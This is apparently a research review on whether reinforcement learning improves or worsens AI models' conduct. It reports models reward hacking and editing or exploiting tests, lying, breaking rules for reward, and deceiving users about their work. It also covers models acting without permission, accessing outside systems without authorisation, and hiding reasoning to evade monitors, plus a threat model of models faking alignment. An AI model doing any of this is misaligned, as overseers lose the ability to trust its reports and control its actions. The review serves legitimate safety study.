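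### When an accurate reward conflicts with a rule

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) shows that an accurate checker in reinforcement learning can do as much harm as a faulty one, such as a set of tests that the model can edit. When a model misbehaves after this kind of training, people usually blame a faulty checker.

Shen built simulated workplaces and used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, to work in them. In one, the model completes computing jobs and may send some of the work to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of requests, but the software doesn't enforce the limit. The model can get more work done by making more requests, and the reward measures the work accurately. Every task can be done within the rules, but the model can get a higher reward by breaking them.

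To prevent this, Shen tried subtracting one point from the reward if the model broke a rule at any time during the task. The program keeps a full record, so a model can't avoid the penalty by fixing the violation before the task ends. The table compares the starting model with copies trained on each reward. Each figure comes from 48 attempts.

| Measure | Before training | Rewarded for work | Rewarded for work, with penalty |
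|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the limit at any point | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke it and earned more than any permitted strategy could | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Finished the job within the limit | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Share of work done, strict limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Share of work done, generous limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Rewarding work alone made the model much more productive and much less law-abiding. A developer who tested it only with the generous limit would have seen its output rise from 0.834 to 0.999 and found nothing wrong. In a second workplace, the model repairs software, publishes reports on whether the repairs work, and is rewarded based on those reports. Its score rose almost to the maximum while the actual repairs got worse, a familiar kind of reward hacking.

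A model can learn to break a rule for reward even when most of its training tasks don't put the two in conflict. Early in training, the model broke the limit profitably in 18.8% of attempts when a quarter of its tasks contained a conflict, and in 81.3% when all of them did. But after 128 updates, the rate with a quarter of conflict tasks reached 97.9%, so mixing in harmless tasks had only delayed the effect. We therefore can't infer much about long runs from Cho and colleagues' short ones, at least where a conflict exists.

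In theory, the penalty works if it exceeds the extra reward that breaking the rule can bring. If a violation earns 0.3 points more than the best permitted strategy, a one-point penalty makes obedience clearly better. Shen's program catches every violation, which is much easier in a simulated workplace than in a real company. If a monitor caught only a fifth of them, the average penalty would be 0.2 points, less than the 0.3 points gained by breaking the rule.

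The penalty's effect carried over to tasks the model hadn't trained on. In one set, an owner changes the rules for validating a product after the model has obtained a passing report, so the model has to get a new one. Both models did all the work, but the one trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of these jobs within the rules, compared with 53.1% for the one trained without it. In another set, an approval message created new obligations. The rates there were 62.5% and 27.1%, so even the model trained with the penalty missed many of these obligations.

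Removing violations was harder than preventing them. When Shen added the penalty to a model first trained without it, the model committed fewer violations than one that continued without the penalty, but it didn't stop entirely. Cheating also increased on tasks outside the training set. After training only on the software-repair tasks, a model was flagged for cheating in 68% of attempts at 25 external puzzles and similar tasks, up from 32% before training. Shen offers the external tasks as illustrations, so the figures don't estimate a general rate.

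These results come from a 4-billion-parameter model that had exceeded the limit in over a quarter of attempts before this training. A stronger model might start out more obedient, but we don't know whether it would resist the same incentive for longer. Shen says answering this requires matched experiments at different model sizes.

### A trained character under pressure

The models in those experiments had whatever values their developers gave them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, instead trained a known set of values into a model and then tried to weaken them. They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model that anyone can download. Its new constitution had five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others.

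The original model rarely chose the listed cheeses or the American company, so these two preferences make it easy to see how much of the new character lasts. After the model was trained on documents about the rules, then to imitate examples, and then by reinforcement learning with a model as judge, it chose the listed cheese and the American company almost every time.

The researchers wrote three versions of the constitution. One gave no reasons for the rules, and another told the model to follow them because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other four rules from loyalty to America. For example, its reason for honesty was that Americans can outcompete foreigners only if their AI tells them the truth. These reasons made little difference to what survived training on checkable tasks.

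#### Ordinary programming

As a control, the researchers trained two of the resulting models for 50 steps on fixing software bugs. They restored the tests before grading so that a model couldn't pass by editing them. Parts of the character weakened even though nothing in this training opposed the constitution. The preference for American companies fell to 59.5% in the model with assigned rules and 77.0% in the one whose rules came from loyalty to America. The cheese preference weakened much less across the various kinds of further training, though one run reduced it to 46.4%.

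The two models also lied more after the bug-fixing training. On MASK, which tests whether models lie under pressure, their rates rose from 18.6% and 18.2%, close to that of the original gpt-oss-20b, to 25.2% and 22.7%. The training hadn't rewarded dishonesty, so this is some evidence against the view that a sound checker leaves conduct unchanged. However, each figure comes from one training run, and the researchers didn't give the original model the same training. It might also have started to lie more, in which case the rise would have little to do with losing the trained character.

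Other behavior was stable. In simulated office work where a model might leak confidential documents, the two models acted harmfully in 7.0% and 3.0% of cases, slightly less often than before the bug-fixing training. They also cheated less on one set of programming tasks.

Perhaps a preference among twelve named cheeses survives because it is narrow and easy to retain, while favouring America affects a much wider range of answers and is easier to disturb. If so, honesty may be easy to disturb too, since it is also broad. This is only a guess from two preferences.

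#### Programming that rewards cheating

The researchers then trained the models on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They measured the effect on separate tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. On one set of these, the original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38%. Training in a new character beforehand did not reliably prevent cheating. The model with assigned rules reached 52% and the one with the American constitution 13%, a gap the researchers attribute to variation between training runs.

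The lying rates were 29.4%, which is higher than after ordinary bug fixing, and 20.0%, which is lower. These runs therefore don't clearly show that rewarding cheating produced more lying than programming practice alone.

The models with a constitution kept some of their character on tasks other than programming. They gamed the grading about half as often as gpt-oss-20b did after the same training, on writing tasks where the prompt included a silly grading rule, such as counting the grateful phrases in a thank-you note.

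#### Harmful requests disguised as mathematics

In the harshest test, the researchers rewarded the model for answering dangerous requests rewritten as mathematics problems and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain language. A judge rather than a checker gave this reward, so the test isn't evidence about ordinary training on checkable tasks, but it shows how long trained values can persist when the reward directly opposes them.

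The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of disguised requests before this training, 82% after 60 steps and 92% after 120. The models trained on a constitution began at 1.4% or less, averaged about 60% after 60 steps and reached 85–91% after 120. When training continued to reward them for following the constitution on some of the prompts, the rate rose more slowly, to about 65% after 120 steps. A version trained without the rule against harm showed about the same delay as the others, so the delay came from something more general than that rule.

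Before 92% of their harmful answers, models with a constitution argued in their reasoning that the rules didn't apply. One decided that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way before only 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no justification. So the constitution still affected the models' reasoning after it had stopped affecting their behavior. A developer who reads the reasoning might catch a model arguing its way around the rules.

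After training on checkable tasks, the models with a constitution kept more of their honesty than of their tendency to refuse. Lying on MASK barely rose in these models, but it did rise in the original gpt-oss-20b.

### Lessons in conversation and conduct at work

Khursheed and colleagues tested whether reminding a model of its values as it learns to program would prevent cheating. They added questions about the constitution to the hackable programming tasks and used a judge to grade the answers. The answers made up about a quarter of the text the model produced in each step. Answering questions about honesty did not reduce the models' cheating at programming. It did reduce how often they gamed the written tasks, where the rates were 26% and 24%, compared with 37% for both when the researchers added ordinary conversation instead.

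The covariance rule makes this less surprising. The judge's score changed how the model answered questions about rules, while cheating on the programming tasks still earned full marks. Shen's penalty, which applied during the work itself, was much more effective. Khursheed and colleagues note that constitution training might have more effect if it also used programming tasks, or more of them.

The same division affects how researchers detect damage. Khursheed and colleagues asked their models eight open-ended questions that often expose emergent misalignment, and found extreme answers at most 0.5% of the time after every kind of training. Someone who ran only that test would conclude that rewarding cheating had done no harm. Elcock and colleagues' tests for 15 traits and Cho and colleagues' tests with harmful prompts also score replies to prompts and don't involve long tasks with tools.

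In other cases, learning to cheat has led to broader misbehavior. The Anthropic model that Owain Evans described learned to cheat at programming and then tried to sabotage safety research. The models differ in size, training and opportunity, so it's hard to know which difference matters. Khursheed and colleagues' training runs on cheating lasted 50 steps and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

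One proposed remedy is to tell the model that cheating during training is acceptable, in the hope that it won't then come to see itself as a model that breaks rules. The evidence Khursheed and colleagues cite on one version of this is discouraging. Jose and Stastny found in 2026 that training a model on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent emergent misalignment once the model learned to hack.

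The table sets out the results by what the training rewarded.

| What training rewarded | Where researchers measured conduct | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, with no bearing on the conduct measured | Replies to single prompts | Small, 1.5 points per trait on average (Elcock and colleagues) |
| Correct answers, where admitting ignorance earns nothing | Questions with no answer | Less willingness to abstain in Tülu 3 (Kirichenko and colleagues) |
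| Bug fixes, with protected tests | Pressure to lie | More lying in both models, with one run each (Khursheed and colleagues) |
| Work accurately measured, with a rule left out of the reward | Long tasks with tools | Jobs finished within the rule fell from 73% to 25% (Shen) |
| Passing tests, with cheating possible | Programming with tools | Cheating rose from 3% to 38% in the original model (Khursheed and colleagues) |

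The strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model isn't in the table, because the best evidence on it comes from imitation. A strong enough penalty would presumably reduce every effect listed, but it would also limit the new skill that developers want from this training.

The first row supports the shared-signal reply least of the five. It shows a model gaining skill while its values stay almost the same, which the strong reading rules out. The other rows count against the reply for a different reason, because the training in them did affect conduct, but mostly for the worse. Shen's penalty is the exception, and it worked because someone wrote the rule into the reward.

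## What have developers seen in their own reasoning models?

Unlike the experiments on small models, developers' reports on their largest models can't isolate one kind of training. But they cover the systems people use, over nearly two years in which reinforcement learning became a much bigger part of training. If a single signal drove both capability and values, each new model should have behaved better as it became more capable.

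### From o1 to Claude Opus 4.5

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike recalls that early reasoning models behaved badly: o1 had high rates of deception in evaluations, o3 lied a lot, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet habitually hacked test cases. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 set a record for deception, most of which Anthropic trained away before release. The trend made Leike nervous enough to write an internal memo about it.

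He now thinks the memo has aged badly, mainly because of results from automated auditing. In an automated audit, a researcher gives an auditor model a scenario to investigate. The model under test might play a shopping assistant for the dark web, or face a threat of shutdown unless it harms someone. The auditor talks with that model and tries to get it to misbehave, and then a judge model scores the whole conversation. Because models do most of the work, a company can run thousands of these conversations.

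By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than the models Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5. Developers were scaling up reinforcement learning throughout this period, so more of it doesn't necessarily make models behave worse.

Skill and conduct improved together, which fits the weak reading of the shared-signal reply. But Leike credits the improvement in conduct to interventions aimed at it, such as the training data Anthropic made to stop its models from blackmailing people. Training for capability hadn't stopped the blackmail.

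Very different behaviour can produce the same average score in these audits. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, gives a score of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. If that is an average over conversations, it could mean slight faults in many of them, or a score of 10 in about 4% and 1 in the rest. The risks of putting the model in charge of a company's computers would be very different in the two cases.

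### Only the easy cases so far?

In November 2025, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were "pretty well aligned". He was still very worried about later models because he thought developers had faced only the easy versions of the problem. The misaligned models they had found showed bad intentions in their written reasoning and misbehaved openly in invented scenarios. Developers can measure such faults, train against them and check whether the training worked.

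Hubinger's greatest worry is reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods, such as running a company. His argument goes as follows:

1. These tasks are valuable, so developers will train models on them, and the tasks reward gaining resources and power.
2. With enough of this training, a model stops drawing on characters from its pretraining text and becomes a coherent agent with long-term goals.
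3. Most such agents would pretend to have good values, because this protects their real goals from further training.
4. The pretence earns the same reward as sincerity, so training no longer corrects the goals underneath.

The last step follows from the covariance rule. The third step is the most open to dispute, because it generalises about agents nobody has built yet. In early 2024, Hubinger estimated a 20–25% chance that this route would prove catastrophic. Nearly two years later, he still considered it the most concerning route and thought developers had done little training of this kind.

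Leike is more optimistic but agrees that alignment is still "on easy mode". He expects that once people can no longer understand what models do, the work will feel like improving a score on an evaluation that nobody can look at or fully trust.

Others think developers have already done most of the difficult work of alignment. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, because no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. The record of 2025 supports his argument, as long as developers can still see failures clearly enough to learn from them.

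### GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of software task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

The model cheated too often for METR to get a clear estimate, because the result depends on how METR counts the cheating attempts. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its early submissions to reveal information about the tests.

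| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measure of what the model can do. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's capability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Cheating therefore makes capability harder to measure, which makes it harder to tell whether capability and bad conduct are rising together.

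The result also weakens the case that models have improved steadily. More than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model was still hacking tests, and more often than its rivals. METR cautions that the wording of instructions can affect the rate of hacking, and its tasks differ from the audits on which GPT-5.2 had done well. The two results therefore don't prove that OpenAI's models got worse between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they do show that one of a developer's models can score well on audits while another has a serious fault.

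METR found the visible misconduct reassuring in one respect, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and concealment, it would probably also detect something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI's extensive monitoring and its policy of not training against the model's written reasoning. Penalising bad intentions in that reasoning may only teach a model to stop writing them down.

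METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. There were some grounds for this concern, since OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct.

### The two Astra models

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) described the company's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, as its most capable widely released model and as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misconduct. OpenAI attributes the improvement to changes ranging from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

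But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When researchers told the model to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it could evade the monitors. This is close to the combination METR had warned about. The number of flags may have halved because the model behaved better, because its reasoning revealed less, or both.

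Some of the improvement seems real, because Astra also took fewer destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in simulated browsing and office work, and a model can't hide those by tidying its reasoning. The evasion came mostly from tests in which researchers asked for it. Still, Hubinger's argument that current problems are easy relied partly on models writing down their bad intentions, which Astra does less.

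Later that month, capability improved while conduct worsened. OpenAI had planned to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal story, reports that the new model was better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

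Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. This suggests that persistence may have made the model both less lazy and more likely to exceed its scope. A persistent model completes more tasks, but it is also more likely to get around restrictions that keep it from finishing. If training rewards finished tasks, it strengthens both behaviours, as it did in Shen's simulated workplaces.

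That explanation is a guess. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause of the regression. The explanation also wouldn't account for the deception, since a model can work hard and report honestly. Whatever the cause, OpenAI had tried to improve both capability and conduct, but conduct got worse as capability improved.

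### What a "low" risk rating covers

In the summer of 2026, developers disclosed that some of their AI agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, partly for what it called "strengthened alignment training". According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if it felt that capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The strong reading rules out the possibility of capabilities outpacing safety and alignment.

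Anthropic responded to the disclosures on 1 September by raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its newest models from "very low" to "low". It kept that rating three weeks later in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

This rating depends on more than the models' values. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies on claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. A badly behaved model could therefore be low-risk if it were weak or well contained. A better-aligned model can also be riskier than its predecessor. According to *Section 4a*, another summary of the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was the best-aligned model it had released and probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. For example, if a new model misbehaves half as often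 but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by half.

Direct evidence about the conduct of Opus 5.5 is mixed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated audit, and that it was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the boundaries it was given or take actions that are hard to reverse. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the safeguards used in production, it had the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests among the models compared, and the highest rate of agreeing to legitimate and dual-use security work. Training may have made it more willing to help with security requests in general, whether legitimate or malicious.

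METR (2026), an outside tester, evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. It examined only whether the model could greatly speed up AI research and did not try to assess the model's alignment.

### Repairing known faults

If developers improve conduct through separate work, the amount of work needed matters. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and hiding uncertainty.

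For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program then measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. A model that goes from 60% to 80%, for example, has closed half the gap. The program combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall.

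The researchers also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They rejected a method if the whole 95% confidence interval for a capability score was below the starting level, so a method that caused a small loss could still pass.

For all ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on larger models and reduced nearly every fault in automated audits. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over, so companies that train against a single test may have the same problem.

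The researchers also compared the agents with 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best methods did better, but the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

A test on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 itself is more relevant here. Agents used only about 2,400 training examples to bring its scores on the ten faults close to those of the released model. So a capable model that still lacked much of its final good conduct could gain a lot of it, on these measures, from very little extra training. We would expect this if capability and values need separate work and the work on values takes fairly little training.

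Fixing a fault takes little effort when good tests for it already exist. The agents knew what they were trying to fix and could measure their progress, which nobody can do with a fault that developers haven't noticed. Monitoring also caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, for instance by secretly using benchmark data. The agents and the model that checked their code were both Opus 4.8. A reader commenting on Leike's essay worried about arrangements like this, because human researchers catch one another's mistakes partly by thinking differently, while copies of one model may miss the same things.

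### Missing comparisons

Developers change many things between one model and the next, including size, pretraining data and several kinds of reward, so nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, can say which change improved the newer model's conduct. To find out, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical large models and leave the alignment work out of one, which would be very expensive.

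A less obvious problem is that developers choose which models to release. Suppose a developer trains ten models, each more capable than the last, and conduct is as likely to worsen as to improve each time. If the developer releases only the models that behave better, the public will see capability and conduct improve together in every release. We would not normally have heard about GPT-6.1 Astra, and know about it only because OpenAI chose to discuss it. Outside evaluation doesn't fully solve this problem because developers sometimes review what evaluators publish. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR let Anthropic review and edit its summary on Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text.

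Models may also behave better because they recognise that they are being tested. Leike's team found a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 much more aware of being evaluated. After the team removed it, the final model was less aware and better behaved, so he thinks awareness explains little of the progress. He doesn't extend that judgement to other companies' models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes a less reassuring result from the next model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to recognising a test, some kinds of misconduct rose modestly, especially cooperation with misuse.

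Developers also use the audits to guide training. Leike considers this one of the audits' strengths, but it makes them less independent as evidence. A company that keeps adjusting a model until its audit score improves should expect a good score, even if the model behaves no better in ways the audit doesn't cover.

### A lasting gap, or one that developers keep closing?

Those limits apply to the table, which lists five of the comparisons developers have made between their own models. One of them has not been mentioned yet. In June 2026, Anthropic judged the conduct of Mythos 5, the more capable model, to be roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

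| Newer model and comparison | Capability | Conduct in the developer's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, against Opus 4 | Higher | Much better in audits |
| Claude Mythos 5, against Opus 4.8 | Higher | About the same |
| GPT-6 Astra, against GPT-5.6 Sol | Higher | Fewer serious flags, but harder to monitor |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, against its predecessor | Higher | More deception, and more acting without permission |
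| Claude Opus 5.5, against Opus 5 | Higher | Best audit scores, but slightly more harmful replies to single requests |

Capability rose every time, while conduct sometimes improved, sometimes stayed the same and sometimes got worse. The weak reading may still be right about the usual direction, though selective release makes that hard to judge. The results for GPT-6.1 Astra contradict the strong reading, unless OpenAI's tests were badly wrong.

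The comparisons can't show whether values lag behind capability permanently or fall behind during training and then catch up. To find out, developers would need to measure each model's conduct after the training that raises capability and again after the work on values. The early versions of Opus 4 and Opus 4.8 give partial evidence of what the first measurement would show, and both suggest a gap that Anthropic later narrowed.

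But the faults also change. In 2025, developers worried about blackmail in invented scenarios, and Anthropic reduced it to almost nothing. In 2026, they worried about agents that exceed their permissions during long tasks, a fault that matters more in models able to work alone for hours. Developers may be fixing each fault they find while new abilities create others. The overall problem could then be growing even as known faults decline, and audits built around known faults would be slow to detect it.

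Anthropic's fix for blackmail relied partly on a reward model, so a preference score did help shape the result. But the score improved the model's conduct because people had noticed the blackmail and made data to discourage it. Other models had been through plenty of preference training without that data, and most were still willing to blackmail.

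## Is judgment returning to capability training through rubrics and model graders?

Automatic checks have made models much better at mathematics and code, but no program can grade a treatment plan, a research report or an answer to the baker. Developers who want similar gains on this kind of work could use RLHF reward models, but *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tend to learn superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need many comparisons. It proposes listing what a good answer to each question should contain and having another model check answers against the list.

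### From a checklist to a reward

The list is called a rubric, and each criterion on it has a weight. The model in training writes several answers, and a grader model marks each criterion as met or not met. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO uses this reward the way it would a test result. A rubric with one criterion that a program can check is an ordinary verifiable reward. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a looser version, in which the grader uses the whole list to give the answer a single mark out of ten.

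OpenAI models wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, mostly from reference answers. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Of its rubric's seven criteria, the two with the most weight require the right formula and a clear recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. Others reward showing the calculation and using the patient's readings correctly, and one penalises ignoring the danger of correcting the acidity too fast. No criterion rewards stating how confident the model is in the dose.

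### When candour pays

Suppose a developer adds that criterion to a simpler rubric. An answer earns 5 points for the correct dose, 2 for a definite recommendation and w for saying honestly how uncertain the dose is. Assume the grader never counts a qualified recommendation as definite, so a candid answer gains w points but loses 2. The starting model is correct half the time and, independently, candid half the time. The table shows the result of training at β = 0.2, which is low because rubric rewards run only from 0 to 1.

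| Weight on candour (w) | Effect of candour on the reward | Candid answers after training | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.29 | 19% | 97% |
| 1 | −0.13 | 35% | 96% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 94% |
| 4 | +0.18 | 71% | 91% |

A candid answer scores higher only if candour adds more points than it loses on the other criteria. Accuracy is high in every row and slightly higher when candour gets no points, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have a small reason to leave the criterion out. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues gave essential criteria a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. With those weights, meeting an optional criterion for candour couldn't make up for missing an important or essential one. According to *Focal Reward* (2026), most existing methods use equal weights or weights set in advance, so people choose the weights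 before training starts.

Even a large weight on candour rewards only what the grader scores as candour. Suppose 10% of answers state a guess as a certainty and then add a stock line about every patient being different, and the grader gives them full marks for both definiteness and candour. The other answers are split evenly between candid and overclaiming ones. With w = 4, training raises the share of answers with the stock line to 28% at β = 0.2 and to 89% at β = 0.05.

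### Gains on open-ended work

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, their best method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on the grader's overall impression. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored up to 7% higher.

A smaller experiment helps to explain the gain. Training on the grader's overall impression gave a HealthBench score of 23.9%. Letting the grader see a reference answer raised this to 31.7%, and using a rubric written without one raised it to 32.0%. A rubric written from a reference answer gave 35.9%, about the same as the physicians' own rubrics (34.8%). Both the rubric and the expert knowledge in the reference answers therefore seem to help. But GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so some of the improvement may come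 from learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The GPQA-Diamond result is less open to this problem because those questions have an answer key.

Some developers have the model grade itself. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that compares pairs of its own answers using several sets of rubrics. One set covers the basic values its developers want, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and people write others for particular kinds of request. The developers first train the model as a critic on preference data. They then keep updating the critic with results from automatically checked tasks, expecting this to improve its judgement of subjective tasks. In July 2025, Kimi K2 ranked fifth on Chatbot Arena, and first among open models, after more than 3,000 votes. That ranking is for the finished model, so we can't tell from it how much self-grading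 helped.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained matching models with and without long reasoning before the answer, using an RLHF reward model that scored only the final answer. Across 40 training runs on two small model families, reasoning added 3–7 points on chat tests and usually 1–3 points on other tasks, such as creative writing. One Llama model averaged 44.0 on chat with reasoning and 35.8 without it, although its general knowledge score was slightly lower with reasoning (70.0 against 71.7). Models that had learned to reason mainly from mathematics scored 10–25 points lower than these reasoning models on chat and writing.

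These results count against the guess by Leike's colleagues that the open-ended tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. They also support the first premise of the shared-signal reply, because the feedback that taught these models to reason about everyday requests came from human preferences. Even a Llama model that went straight from pretraining to this training, with no imitation stage, improved its average chat score from −28.7 to 15.6, though much of that gain is probably readiness.

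The best of these small models, with 8 billion parameters, also beat GPT-4o by 50.4 to 46.2 on WildBench, a chat test judged by a model. The smaller model probably isn't a better adviser than GPT-4o in general, so the test may be rewarding something other than good advice.

### Learning to please the grader

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a model's improvement on a rubric is real. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the same answers against them. The table gives the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models judged unmet.

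| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak grader, the panel judged most of the new credit undeserved. The medical model's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but nothing in the training reward indicated that training should stop. DeepSeek's developers had kept their preference stage short because of similar problems. Training a larger model didn't help, since models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak grader just as much.

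The graders gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, inferred claims that the answer never made, or accepted anything on roughly the right topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes as the weak grader, in nearly the same proportions. Better graders therefore seem to make the same kinds of mistakes, but less often.

However, a good grader can't make up for a bad rubric. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the strong grader to the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without them it preferred the original's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 1.02 lower for overall quality.

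Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in what rubrics reward. Criteria that reward including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward avoiding a fault carried 8.6%. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. It is fairly easy to list the facts an answer should mention but very hard to list all the ways it could mislead. The evidence is correlational and comes from only one training run for each combination of grader and subject. The pattern also isn't universal, as *Autorubric* (2026) found in a small experiment with expert-written criteria, where answers became 33% shorter as their rubric scores rose.

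### Planted flaws and stronger graders

A real grader has many biases at once, so it's hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced a known bias by adding 0.5 to the reward of any answer with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. By the covariance rule, such a feature should spread slowly at first if it is rare or usually accompanies bad answers.

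The results fit this fairly well. Models learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. They learned fastest, in 68 to 116 steps, when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. When it was much rarer in good answers, they took 460 steps or more. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover in the other two settings.

Training with a planted bias that rewarded self-praise lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bias raised it to 47.4. A model trained on a different dataset with the same bias became much worse at following instructions, but its score on Arena-Hard, a popular chat test, rose slightly, so a developer relying on that test would have missed the damage.

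Models may still exploit a grader that reasons before scoring, but in a different way. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared graders trained to score answers immediately with graders trained to reason first, using a stronger model's scores as the standard. Models trained with the immediate graders soon got high scores from those graders but low scores from the stronger model. Models trained with the reasoning graders also got high scores from the stronger model, but by learning to write answers that misled it. One 8-billion-parameter model won about 90% of its creative writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash by misleading GPT-4.1, the judge on that test.

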